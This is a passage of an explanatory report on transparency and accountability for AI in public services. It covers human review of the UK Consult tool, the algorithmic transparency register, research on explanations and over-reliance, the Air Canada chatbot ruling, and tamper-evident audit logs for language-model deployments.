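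However, edits reveal only the errors that reviewers noticed. An unchanged answer may mean that Consult was right or that the reviewer was tired. The Department for Transport developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, and its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) provides the best evidence on this. It reports an F1 score of 0.75 when people sorted the answers without seeing the tool's choices, and 0.93 when they amended those choices. The two tests used different questions, and people had written the themes in the first test, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to reviewers deferring to the tool. But the gap is large enough that any score from reviewers who saw the tool's answers may be inflated. In the early test of Consult, the two officials identified the themes themselves, and both matched their supervisor more closely than the tool did.

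The Incubator could measure this directly. It could plant wrong themes in a small share of answers and count how many the reviewers caught, or leave the boxes blank for some reviewers and compare their choices with those of the other reviewers.

Workload will make the problem harder. One Scottish reviewer said "it would be great not to have to do 100% checking", and others agreed, though they still wanted some human checks. Experts spent 22 hours checking the water results. At the Scottish reviewers' pace of 23 seconds an answer, they could have checked about 3,400 answers in that time, but the Commission had received more than 50,000 responses, many of which answered several questions.

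Checking a sample is reasonable if the sample is random and large enough for the decision. The Department for Transport goes further and suggests making formal review of the sorting optional, so that people can concentrate on the list of themes and the final synthesis. This may be the best use of their time if accuracy is the only worry. But the register entry for Consult also mentions legal concerns about whether officials who use AI have properly read and considered every response, and a good F1 score on a sample does not resolve those concerns.

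### What disappears if nobody edits the themes

If the department kept GPT-4o but stopped having officials edit the list, the deployment would be worse in several ways, even though the model and its documents would be the same.

Some themes would be missing. The transport tool found about 75% of the themes that people had identified independently, and in live use its first list contained 90% of the themes that remained after human review. Other themes would be present but useless for the decision. The Scottish officials split a theme about "all protected characteristics", such as age and disability, into one theme for each characteristic because they knew which information the policy required. A model given only the answers and a short summary of the consultation could easily have left these characteristics in a single theme.

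Consult also often failed to flag answers that fell outside the list. In Scotland it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added the label, it replaced "No Reason Given". Without their corrections, the results would have recorded people who gave a reason as having given none. In Pathways to Work, Consult had no label for points outside the list, and reviewers needed one for 4.5% of answers.

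The analysts who review the sorting make these last corrections, and removing them too could change the main finding. For one Scottish question, Consult counted 318 answers for one theme and 277 for another. After review the counts were 250 and 329, so the themes swapped first and second place. Makinson and colleagues describe the effect of such changes on the rankings as negligible, and for most themes it was, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer before and after review.

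Human editing also has faults. When the Scottish reviewers looked again at the answers they had marked "Other", they found that most were covered by themes in Consult's original long list that the officials had edited out. The officials found the work exhausting, with each round as hard as the last, and afterwards advised other departments to trust the first list more. This is a reason to keep the long list available during the review, and to record who removed a theme and why.

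The public seems to want both human oversight and a record of it. The *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) from Nesta, a British innovation charity, describes discussions about Consult with 144 people, 85% of whom considered human oversight a necessary safeguard. Nesta advises departments to record how they decided on the themes. It also considers its favourable assessment out of date if the Incubator removes human approval of the themes or extends the tool to interpretation and decisions.

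### A count, a summary and a decision

Even within Consult, the same model does some tasks better than others. In the early test, it agreed with the supervisor about 95% of the time on whether an answer was relevant and 85% on whether the answer was for or against the proposal, compared with 62% on themes. The tasks also differ in how easily people can check the results.

A count is the easiest result to check. According to the Pathways results, 14% of the 8,090 answers about trying work called for more accountability from employers. Someone with access to the answers could draw 400 at random and count how many make that point. If the published figure is right, the sample should come within about 3.4 percentage points of it 95 times out of 100. At 19 seconds an answer, the reading would take about two hours. Careful readers will disagree about borderline answers, so the check could not settle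 a difference of a point or two, but it would expose a serious miscount. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) treats this kind of traceability, whether users can link a claim to its source, as something to evaluate separately from a model's performance.

An outsider can do this only if the government publishes the responses. The Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024) lets anyone read the responses whose writers agreed to publication. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* (2025) records a minister telling Parliament that it was for the Commission to decide whether to publish the water submissions.

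Readers can check the arithmetic even without the answers. The Pathways response reports that over half of the answers to the PIP question (5,917, or 51.6%) asked the government to keep the existing criteria. But 5,917 is only 47% of the 12,526 answers that the department reports for that question. The percentage fits a total of about 11,470. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as blank answers, but "over half" is true only with the smaller total. The tables also have a row for "Other", which combines less common themes with answers that made no real point. In the first eight questions this row ranges from 25% to 47%, and readers cannot tell how much of it comes from each group.

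A summary of what people want is much harder to check. The department's executive summary reports "broad support" for the principle of giving disabled people a right to try work, but the ten themes listed for the question about trying work don't include support for that proposal. The claim may rest on campaign surveys, which found support for a similar policy, or on an official's overall impression of the answers. A second official could read the same material and disagree, even if both had counted correctly. They might give different weight to a charity that speaks for thousands of members, or to the 32,788 responses that came through a single campaigning platform. The people who respond to a consultation are also not a random sample of the public, so even a perfect count describes only the responses.

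Rereading answers is even less useful for checking a decision. The government announced during the consultation that it would not go ahead with the PIP change, before Consult had sorted the full set of answers. Anyone who saw only the final table, which listed opposition to the change first, might conclude that ministers dropped the change because of the count. To find out why they dropped it, one would need their own explanation and the advice they received.

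Human review, the register's remedy for an opaque model, is therefore convincing when the model sorts answers, because the reviewer has everything she needs on the screen. If the same model wrote the executive summary, she would have to read thousands of answers to check it as thoroughly. If it recommended a policy, she would also have to weigh costs and competing interests that appear in none of the answers.

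### What the register tells an outsider

The entry for Consult follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template with fields for the tool's owner, purpose, place in the decision process, technical design, data and risks. Much of this would not appear on a model card. The entry names the director of the Incubator as the person responsible, describes how officials worked before the tool, and explains why the team rejected an older method of finding topics. It sets out each step from question to themes, and reports that users must read a statement about the tool before using it. It states that there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions. For GPT-4o, the entry mostly links to OpenAI's system card.

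This makes it a fair but outdated description of a deployment. The department published the entry on 14 May 2025, listing the phase as "Pre-deployment" and usage as a limited number of test users, although the Scottish test on a live consultation had already taken place. By October the Department for Work and Pensions had presented results from Consult to Parliament, but the entry was still unchanged in May 2026. "Pre-deployment" is defensible in one sense, since the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* still described the work in September 2026 as testing on a small number of live consultations, with a wider rollout planned for 2027. But in those consultations, the tool was already processing real people's responses.

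The entry also omits several things that an outsider would need:

- The consultations that used Consult, and the results of the later evaluations.
- The share of answers that people check, and how they choose them.
- The changes officials made to the themes, and who approved the final list.
- The exact model. The field for its version contains "2024-02-01", the version of the interface through which Consult reaches GPT-4o. That date is earlier than GPT-4o's release, and it does not show which of the model's retrained versions Consult used.

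A respondent who suspects that Consult misread his answer would learn from the entry that each department handles complaints in its own way, but not how to find out which themes were assigned to his answer.

The standard is government policy, not statute. Central government has required it since an announcement in February 2024 and encourages other public bodies to use it, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. A British city's benefits office could therefore ignore it. The requirement covers tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about people, with narrow exemptions for matters such as national security. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, an organisation can meet its commitment by showing how it plans to publish a record.

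Departments were slow to comply. According to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*, only two more records had appeared in 2024 when the Guardian reported on the issue that November. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the newspaper that the public sector "hasn’t taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about its algorithms. In May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* still listed completing the records as a task for the coming year, along with checking whether existing ones achieve their purpose.

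## A survey of 400 people: which explanations serve which audience

The register entry for Consult is public, but the man with multiple sclerosis who answered the disability consultation would have to know that it exists, find it, and work out what "2024-02-01" means in the version field. An official who runs a similar tool would find the same page far more useful. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this kind of difference is by surveying 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. The end-users were much less satisfied than the others with what they could find out, although all three groups wanted largely the same things.

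### What people want and what they can find

When Smith and colleagues asked what mattered most in using AI, every group put accuracy and the protection of personal data first. But builders cared more than end-users about understanding how a system works, and policymakers cared more than either group about knowing that an output came from AI.

The participants then considered 13 features. Six of these are things a person might see while using a system: labels that disclose AI, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, usage limits, citations and the system prompt. The other seven concern how an organisation builds and oversees the system: information on training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy information and ways to seek redress. Participants rated each feature's importance from 1 to 5 and reported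 whether a tool they had used recently or regularly provided it. The researchers then calculated a gap:

gap = average importance, rescaled to 0–100 − percentage who answered "yes" among those who answered "yes" or "no"

If a group rates citations 4 out of 5, which converts to 75 on a 0-to-100 scale, and 50% of those who answer say their tool has them, the gap is 75 minus 50, or 25 points.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
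|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Current practice meets their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The gaps in the table come from the paper's main chart, but the paper's text gives them as 35, 17 and 22. With either set of figures, the groups differ in what they can find but want it almost equally.

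The gap is a rough measure because it subtracts the share of people who have a feature from an average rating. If everybody rated a feature 4 out of 5 and three-quarters of them had it, the gap would be zero, even though a quarter didn't have it. The gap also leaves out everyone who answered "I don't know", which 97 people did for public documentation and 121 for independent audits, but no more than 35 for any feature that users see on the screen. Someone who doesn't know whether documentation exists gets little from it, and counting these people as "no" would widen the gaps, most of all for documentation and audits.

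Many end-users who answered "no" when asked about documentation were probably mistaken, since most large developers publish some. Smith and colleagues deliberately measured what people perceive because, in their view, a document nobody can find doesn't inform anyone. The few end-users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness 69 out of 100, while builders rated it 80. The end-users' score is respectable, but those who have heard of system cards are likely to be more technical than the rest.

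For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people, some experts and some analysts without training in machine learning. They found that the standard model card mainly suits experts. One expert called it "fantastic for an engineer" but was not sure what the engineer's client would need. Crisan and colleagues designed a card that let analysts type in their own sentences and see how the model handled them.

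Much of what end-users want is also outside the developer's control. The benefits office could add citations, a privacy notice and a complaints route to its chat window without the developer's help, and no model card could supply them. End-users' largest gap, 55 points, was for confidence indicators, which are harder to provide because a model's stated confidence is often too high.

### The same person with a different question

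Everyone in the survey imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and picked the three most useful additions to its answer. The most common choice was an explanation (74%), followed by sources (64%) and a confidence figure (48%). End-users then imagined asking about a headache that had lasted more than four hours. The share who picked usage limits rose from 12% to 44%, the largest shift in the survey.

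This suggests that needs depend on the task as well as the audience, since the same people answered both questions a few minutes apart. But the wording of the statement of limits also changed with the topic. For the north pole question, the statement was that the system was for study support and not for final academic claims, which is little help to someone asking where the pole is. For the headache question, it included advice to consult a medical professional. People may have picked it because that was good advice, and the experiment cannot separate this from a general wish for usage limits. Among builders, who had to choose a model for a new product, the share picking limits also rose, from 15% to 38%.

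The sample is a more serious weakness. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own professional networks. About two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and 59% used generative AI every day. Most of the policymakers came from the networks, and people who know AI transparency researchers are more likely than most to have heard of a model card. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether most builders came from Prolific or the networks. With only 56 policymakers, their 49% would have a margin of error of about 13 points even if the sample were random, so we can't use it to judge whether they are better or worse served than builders. The difference between end-users and the other two groups is large enough that I would be surprised if a better sample reversed it.

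Probably fewer than 32% of end-users have read a model card. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded guide for managers based partly on the same survey, describes the 32% as the share who had ever accessed one, but the survey paper describes these people only as aware of model cards.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

People can want explanations that do not help them. Researchers had found this with much simpler models before chatbots were common. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference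 in behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula seems to have taken up their attention, because the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout. People who saw a formula also did better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. A benefits office could adopt both remedies with little effort by flagging unusual claims and having the caseworker note her own view before she opens the draft.

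Expertise does not reliably prevent misplaced trust in explanations. Smith and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists over-trusted and misused popular interpretability tools, including SHAP, because the charts gave them a false sense of security.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations from a language model on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after reading an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, which gave supporting details rather than an account of how the model reached its answer, and some came with links to sources. The last two columns of the table show the calculated share of people's final answers that would have been correct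 if the AI had been right 50% or 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct, AI right 50% | Correct, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

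Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether or not it was right, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Which is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Explanations look good with a reliable system because agreeing with it is usually correct, but they offer little protection when it is wrong.

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the absolute levels.

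Only 22–28% of people opened a source when they had the chance. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when the AI's answer was wrong, so anyone who checked could discover the mistake. But if the chat window had cited last year's leaflet to the woman with the rent supplement, opening it could have confirmed the wrong answer.

Some explanations helped by accident. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful if it contains something the reader can check.

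### Explanations that people like

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used answers that were much harder to check. They gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were right. The participants had finished high school, but most could not solve the problems themselves. They earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the answers were right. Each of the five groups of 25 saw the answers in a different form.

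| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help. Their data support this only weakly. People who saw the written reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and they judged as accurately overall as people who saw both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation could easily be due to chance. The idea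 is promising but needs a larger test.

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the model's own written reasoning. Yet the argument was less closely connected to how the AI had reached its answer, because a different model had written it afterwards to defend that answer.

This is a reason for caution about the survey, in which explanations were the most popular addition to the answer about the north pole. The sample explanation was a chatbot's statement that it had reviewed several sources and chosen the one with the strongest scientific consensus, a claim readers could not verify. Citations have better experimental support, and end-users rated them more highly than the other groups did.

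### Cards that state what a reader may conclude

An accurate explanation can also mislead. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have reversed the decision. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would work too, and that the advice will still hold when she has saved the money at 34, but with a complex model either assumption may be false.

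The proposed remedy is an explanation card, on which the provider states what the reader may and may not conclude. To write one, the provider first has to test the model around the suggested change. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant x a score f(x) and approves the loan when the score is at least t. The suggested change is stable if the provider can find a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each feature, with the changed applicant between them, such that:

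f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

The applicant can then rely on the advice as long as her circumstances stay within those limits. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative about the model's behaviour if it has a stable region of this kind, or if the same change would work for similar applicants. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

Their sample card, for a model trained on old German credit records, advises a refused applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid if she keeps her savings above that amount and does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the result. A second card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. It adds a range to the usual SHAP chart, and a very wide range is a sign that the chart does not reflect how the prediction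 changes with a patient's age.

The cards move responsibility from the reader to the provider, which is sensible because the applicant cannot test the bank's model. But they cover models that make predictions from tables of data, and Günther and colleagues leave to future studies whether people understand them. The benefits office could not offer the same guarantee, because a language model's inputs do not have clear upper and lower limits, but it could use the same format. A note beside a citation in the chat window might state that the system retrieved this leaflet before answering, and that this does not prove that the leaflet is current or that the answer follows from it.

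### Model cards for students and a governance team

Fontys ICT, a Dutch school of applied sciences, rewrote developers' documentation for its own readers. Huijts and Suilen (2025), in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, describe a six-month pilot in which 300 users reached several companies' models through one website. When a student first chose a model that required consent, a window showed where the model processed data, what it did badly and what it cost. The student had to tick a box for each risk and could not accept them all at once. A link led to a full card with 12 sections.

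The full card also serves the people who decide which models the school should offer. It includes information that a developer could not know or would have little reason to mention, such as who at the school may use the model and which competing models would do the job more cheaply. For example, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 advises students to use a smaller model for simple factual questions.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. That card gives the model's release date as September 2024, but the identifier beside it contains the date 29 September 2025. It lists the price of GPT-4o as €0.03–0.15 per million tokens (fragments of text) in one section and €5–15 in another, so a student comparing costs could be wrong by a factor of about 100. Someone at the school also has to revise each card when a developer changes its model or terms.

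Nobody has yet tested whether the notices lead students to make better choices. Huijts and Suilen compare them to cookie notices, which many people dismiss without reading. Separate boxes may slow students down, but students can still tick them all without thinking about the risks.

### Whether tailored documents can still be compared

The main objection to writing for each audience is that readers can no longer compare reports. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on decades of work on companies' sustainability reports. They accept that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions and that no single report can satisfy them all. But they also want standard topics, formats and methods, so that readers can compare companies and follow each one over time.

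The objection has some force. If three suppliers each wrote a friendly notice for benefits claimants, the office could not use the notices to choose a supplier. A supplier that decides what each reader sees can also decide what to leave out. It might tell an auditor that the system gets 12% of questions about disability supplements wrong, but tell claimants only that it can make mistakes, which is true but doesn't show them how large the risk is.

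One solution is to keep a common record and vary the presentation. Evaluation Cards already do this for test scores, with separate views for researchers and policy staff. Similarly, every model's full card at Fontys has the same 12 headings, and the short notice covers a few of them. An outsider can then check the short version against the long one.

This works when people need the same facts in different words, but sometimes they need different facts. A claimant who lost her supplement wants to know why, and has little use for a format for comparing the reason with another supplier's. An auditor wants the error rate across thousands of claims, and needs the office to measure it the same way every year. Günther and colleagues likewise argue that no single explanation card could suit every method and use. Smith and Luka similarly divide documents into model documentation for builders and system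 documentation for deployers.

Comparability therefore matters most in documents for buyers, auditors and regulators, and much less in an explanation of one person's case. Smith and colleagues reject a single standard for everyone but accept that common documentation and benchmark reports can serve particular groups. They also warn against using end-users' unfamiliarity with model cards as an excuse to publish less, because builders and policymakers do use them. The benefits office could write to each claimant in plain terms and report its errors to an auditor in a fixed format if it had kept the records that both documents require, but it has none for its evening chats.

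## Air Canada's chatbot and OpenAI's chat logs: what records show afterwards

Like the woman with the rent supplement, Air Canada customer Jake Moffatt lost money by acting on a chatbot's wrong answer, but Moffatt had taken a screenshot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. He ruled without learning what kind of system the chatbot was.

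### A case that turned on a screenshot

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that the discount did not cover requests made after the trip.

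Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day and later a return ticket. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. An employee replied that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its information was misleading, that it gave the information negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The screenshot and the airline's web page showed that the information was misleading. On most of the other points, the airline made arguments without providing evidence for them.

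| Subject | Air Canada's argument | What it submitted |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | It is not liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, tell people | Nothing about the chatbot, and no reason for the rule |
| The correct policy | Moffatt could have found it elsewhere on the website | A screenshot of part of the page |
| The contract | Its terms ruled out the claim | No copy of the terms |
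| The size of the discount | A general denial of everything Moffatt alleged | No fares |
| A $200 coupon | The tribunal should deduct it from the award | No proof that Moffatt had accepted it |

Rivers called the first argument "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. For the discount, he drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the party that failed to provide it. An Air Canada representative had told Moffatt by phone that the fare would be about $380 each way, so Rivers used that figure.

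He listed every fare, fee and tax, so anyone can check his award. The damages are $20 too low because he added up the two original tickets to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and one of the discounted tickets to $474.23 instead of $464.23.

Rivers could decide the case without knowing how the chatbot worked internally. He compared its sentence with one on a web page, and it did not matter to him that a chatbot had produced the first. The chatbot may not have used generative AI, since Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Air Canada had explained exactly how the chatbot produced the sentence, Moffatt would still have relied on it and lost money. Evidence that the airline had tested the chatbot's answers against its policies might have helped its case more, because that bears on whether it took reasonable care.

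A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and other disputes would need more evidence than a screenshot. Someone who suspected that a chatbot gave worse answers to customers who wrote in poor English would need thousands of conversations to prove it. Air Canada's engineers also could not learn from a screenshot why the chatbot had contradicted the website, or how many other customers had received the same answer.

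### What to keep for each answer

Suppose the benefits office starts to log its evening chats. In March a man asks how much he may earn before his rent supplement falls, and the chatbot answers $400 a month, although the limit had risen to $520 on 1 January. He turns down extra shifts. In April he learns about the new limit and complains, and the office opens the record of his chat.

| Field | Entry in the record | What it helps to settle |
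|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March, 19:42 | Which rules and which setup applied |
| Model version | The supplier's dated version | Whether the supplier had changed the model |
| System prompt | Version 14, with the full text | Whether the office's instructions caused the mistake |
| User input | The man's question and his earlier messages | Whether he had asked about something else |
| Retrieved passages | Rent leaflet, page 2, 2025 edition, with its text | Whether the source was wrong |
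| Tool calls | None | Whether the system looked up his own case |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2 | How much the answer might vary |
| Filter actions | None | Whether a filter blocked or changed anything |
| Output | "You can earn up to $400 a month" | What the office told him |
| Human edits and approval | None | Whether anybody checked the answer |

The leaflet in the record gives the limit as $400, so the model repeated its source accurately. Staff find that a colleague uploaded the 2026 leaflet in January but left the old one in the collection that the chat window searches. To check that the old leaflet caused the mistake, they ask the man's question 20 times with it in the collection and 20 times without it. The answer is $400 in 19 of the first 20 runs and $520 in all of the second 20.

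They then search the log for the old page's identifier and find 140 other conversations since 1 January in which the model received that page. They can read those conversations, identify the people who got the wrong limit and write to them, which a screenshot would not have made possible.

The record helps only if the office saved the passage itself, because a link would now lead to the corrected leaflet and the answer would look like the model's invention. The office also has to record the model's dated version, since OpenAI retrained GPT-4o without renaming it, and keep the complete text the model received, since xAI's published prompts lacked the lines that caused Grok's objectionable outputs.

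For the caseworker's letters, the last row would contain the most information: the draft, the signed letter, the differences between them, and who signed the letter and when. If an error appears in the signed letter but not in the draft, there is no point in investigating the model.

### How an audit trail exposes tampering

A record that the office can edit without detection is weak evidence in a dispute with the office. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a time-ordered record in which later changes are detectable. The record covers the system's whole life, including the choice of model, further training, tests, deployments, prompt changes, approvals and incidents.

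One of their examples is an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was live, what prompt it had and who had approved it. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. In another example, a health system suspects that an assistant for drafting medical notes contributed to delays in following up abnormal test results. It needs to know how often clinicians accepted a draft almost unchanged. The benefits office could work out the equivalent figure for its letters by comparing the drafts with the signed versions.

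In the proposed design, small programs called emitters sit inside an organisation's existing software. When somebody changes a prompt template or a filter blocks an answer, an emitter produces an event with the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A store adds the event to the end of the trail. An auditor can pick out every event with the same deployment identifier and read them in order.

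Tampering is detectable because each event contains a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. If anyone changes a single character of the text, the code comes out completely different. The trail calculates each hash from the event and from the hash before it:

hash of event *n* = SHA-256(event *n*, hash of event *n* − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard method of calculating hashes. The first event has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead.

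Suppose event 57 records the removal of the old leaflet on 14 April, and someone at the office changes the date to 2 January. The event no longer matches its hash. If the forger calculates a new hash for event 57, event 58 no longer matches, because its hash depended on the old one. An auditor runs a program that recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole file could still change event 57 and recalculate every hash after it, producing a consistent forgery. Someone could also delete the latest events and leave a shorter chain that passes the check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or lodging evidence of the trail with an outside timestamping service. The benefits office could get much of the same protection by emailing the latest hash to its auditor every evening, since a rewritten or shortened trail would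 no longer contain the hash the auditor held. No method of this kind can reveal an event the office never recorded.

The trail also includes people's decisions. An approval is logged as an event that lists who gave it, the reason, any conditions, references to supporting documents, and the identifiers of whatever it covers. A manager might approve the deployment "evening-chat" for general questions only, until the end of June. When the auditor looks up "evening-chat", she sees this approval in the same timeline as the upload of the new leaflet, so she can tell whether anyone approved the upload and whether they did so before it went live. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk uses could require an approval before every deployment. The trail would show that the manager had approved the deployment, but not whether she had read the test results first.

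The supplier's records are harder to obtain because suppliers may not want to share their logs. They could instead publish a signed reference to an event, with the model's version and a few other harmless details, and the office could add this to its own records.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of the system to show that it needs few changes to existing software, but they have not tested whether auditors find it useful. For each answer, their version keeps hashes of the request and the response, with only an optional short preview of the text. This is good for privacy but limits what anyone can find out later. If Air Canada had the exact text of a response, it could have used a hash to confirm that its chatbot had produced it, but nobody could have used the hash to recover a lost answer or discover an outdated leaflet. For that, an office needs a fuller log with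 stricter access, which the trail can point to.

### What happened and what supported the answer

Even the fuller log only lists events. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works related to tracing AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools. It distinguishes a record of how a run unfolded from a record of the evidence for its conclusions. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a sound document can justify an answer that the model would have given without it.

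The survey defines nine relations between the items in a run. Four of them cover most of what the office would want to know about the $400 answer.

| Question | Relation | How the office can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model receive the leaflet? | Use | The software logs it |
| Does the leaflet back up the answer? | Support | Someone compares the two texts |
| Would the answer have been different without the leaflet? | Depend-on | Staff repeat the question without it |
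| Had a newer rule replaced the leaflet? | Invalidate | Someone checks the dates and which document has authority |

Only the first row comes straight from the log. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend marking whether the software recorded each link in a record, a person or another model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. They consider declared links the weakest. A citation of the leaflet under an answer in the chat window would be a declared link, and the model may have cited a page it did not use. The same applies to a model's written reasoning, even when the log preserves every word of it.

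This matters most when an office has to assign blame. The log proves only that the old leaflet reached the model. The evidence that the leaflet caused the mistake comes from the 40 repeated questions, so the office's report should attribute that conclusion to the test.

Tracing tools do not yet do all of this. None of the benchmarks listed in Wang and colleagues' survey tests a complete chain from sources to final answer, and the descriptions of the tracing systems it covers do not establish any protection against tampering. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed some systems. A buyer should still ask the seller of a tracing product which links it records and which it infers.

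### What a log cannot settle

A complete log does not show that an answer was right. The record of the man's chat was complete, but staff recognised the mistake only because they knew the new limit. If the new leaflet had contained a misprint, the log would have shown that the model used the current source correctly and still gave a wrong answer.

Repeating a question may also produce a different answer. Models usually generate text partly at random, and even when the office turns this off, small numerical differences on the supplier's servers can change the result. The staff therefore asked the question 20 times. If the original mistake had appeared once, they would have learned that the setup could produce it, but not why it had done so for this man.

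A supplier can also retire a hosted model. The log would still show what the office told the man and which leaflet the model had received, but nobody could ask that model the same question with the leaflet removed. The office can reduce this risk by running such tests soon after a complaint or by requiring the supplier to keep old versions available. With an open-weight model, it could keep its own copy.

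### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A log detailed enough to explain a chat is also a record of private conversations, and litigants may seek access to it, as they did in lawsuits over ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other news organisations later brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how it used their journalism.

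OpenAI was routinely deleting some of those logs. According to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. It also keeps logs of what business customers send and receive through its programming interface (API) for 30 days.

On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Ona T. Wang, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, and most API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers.

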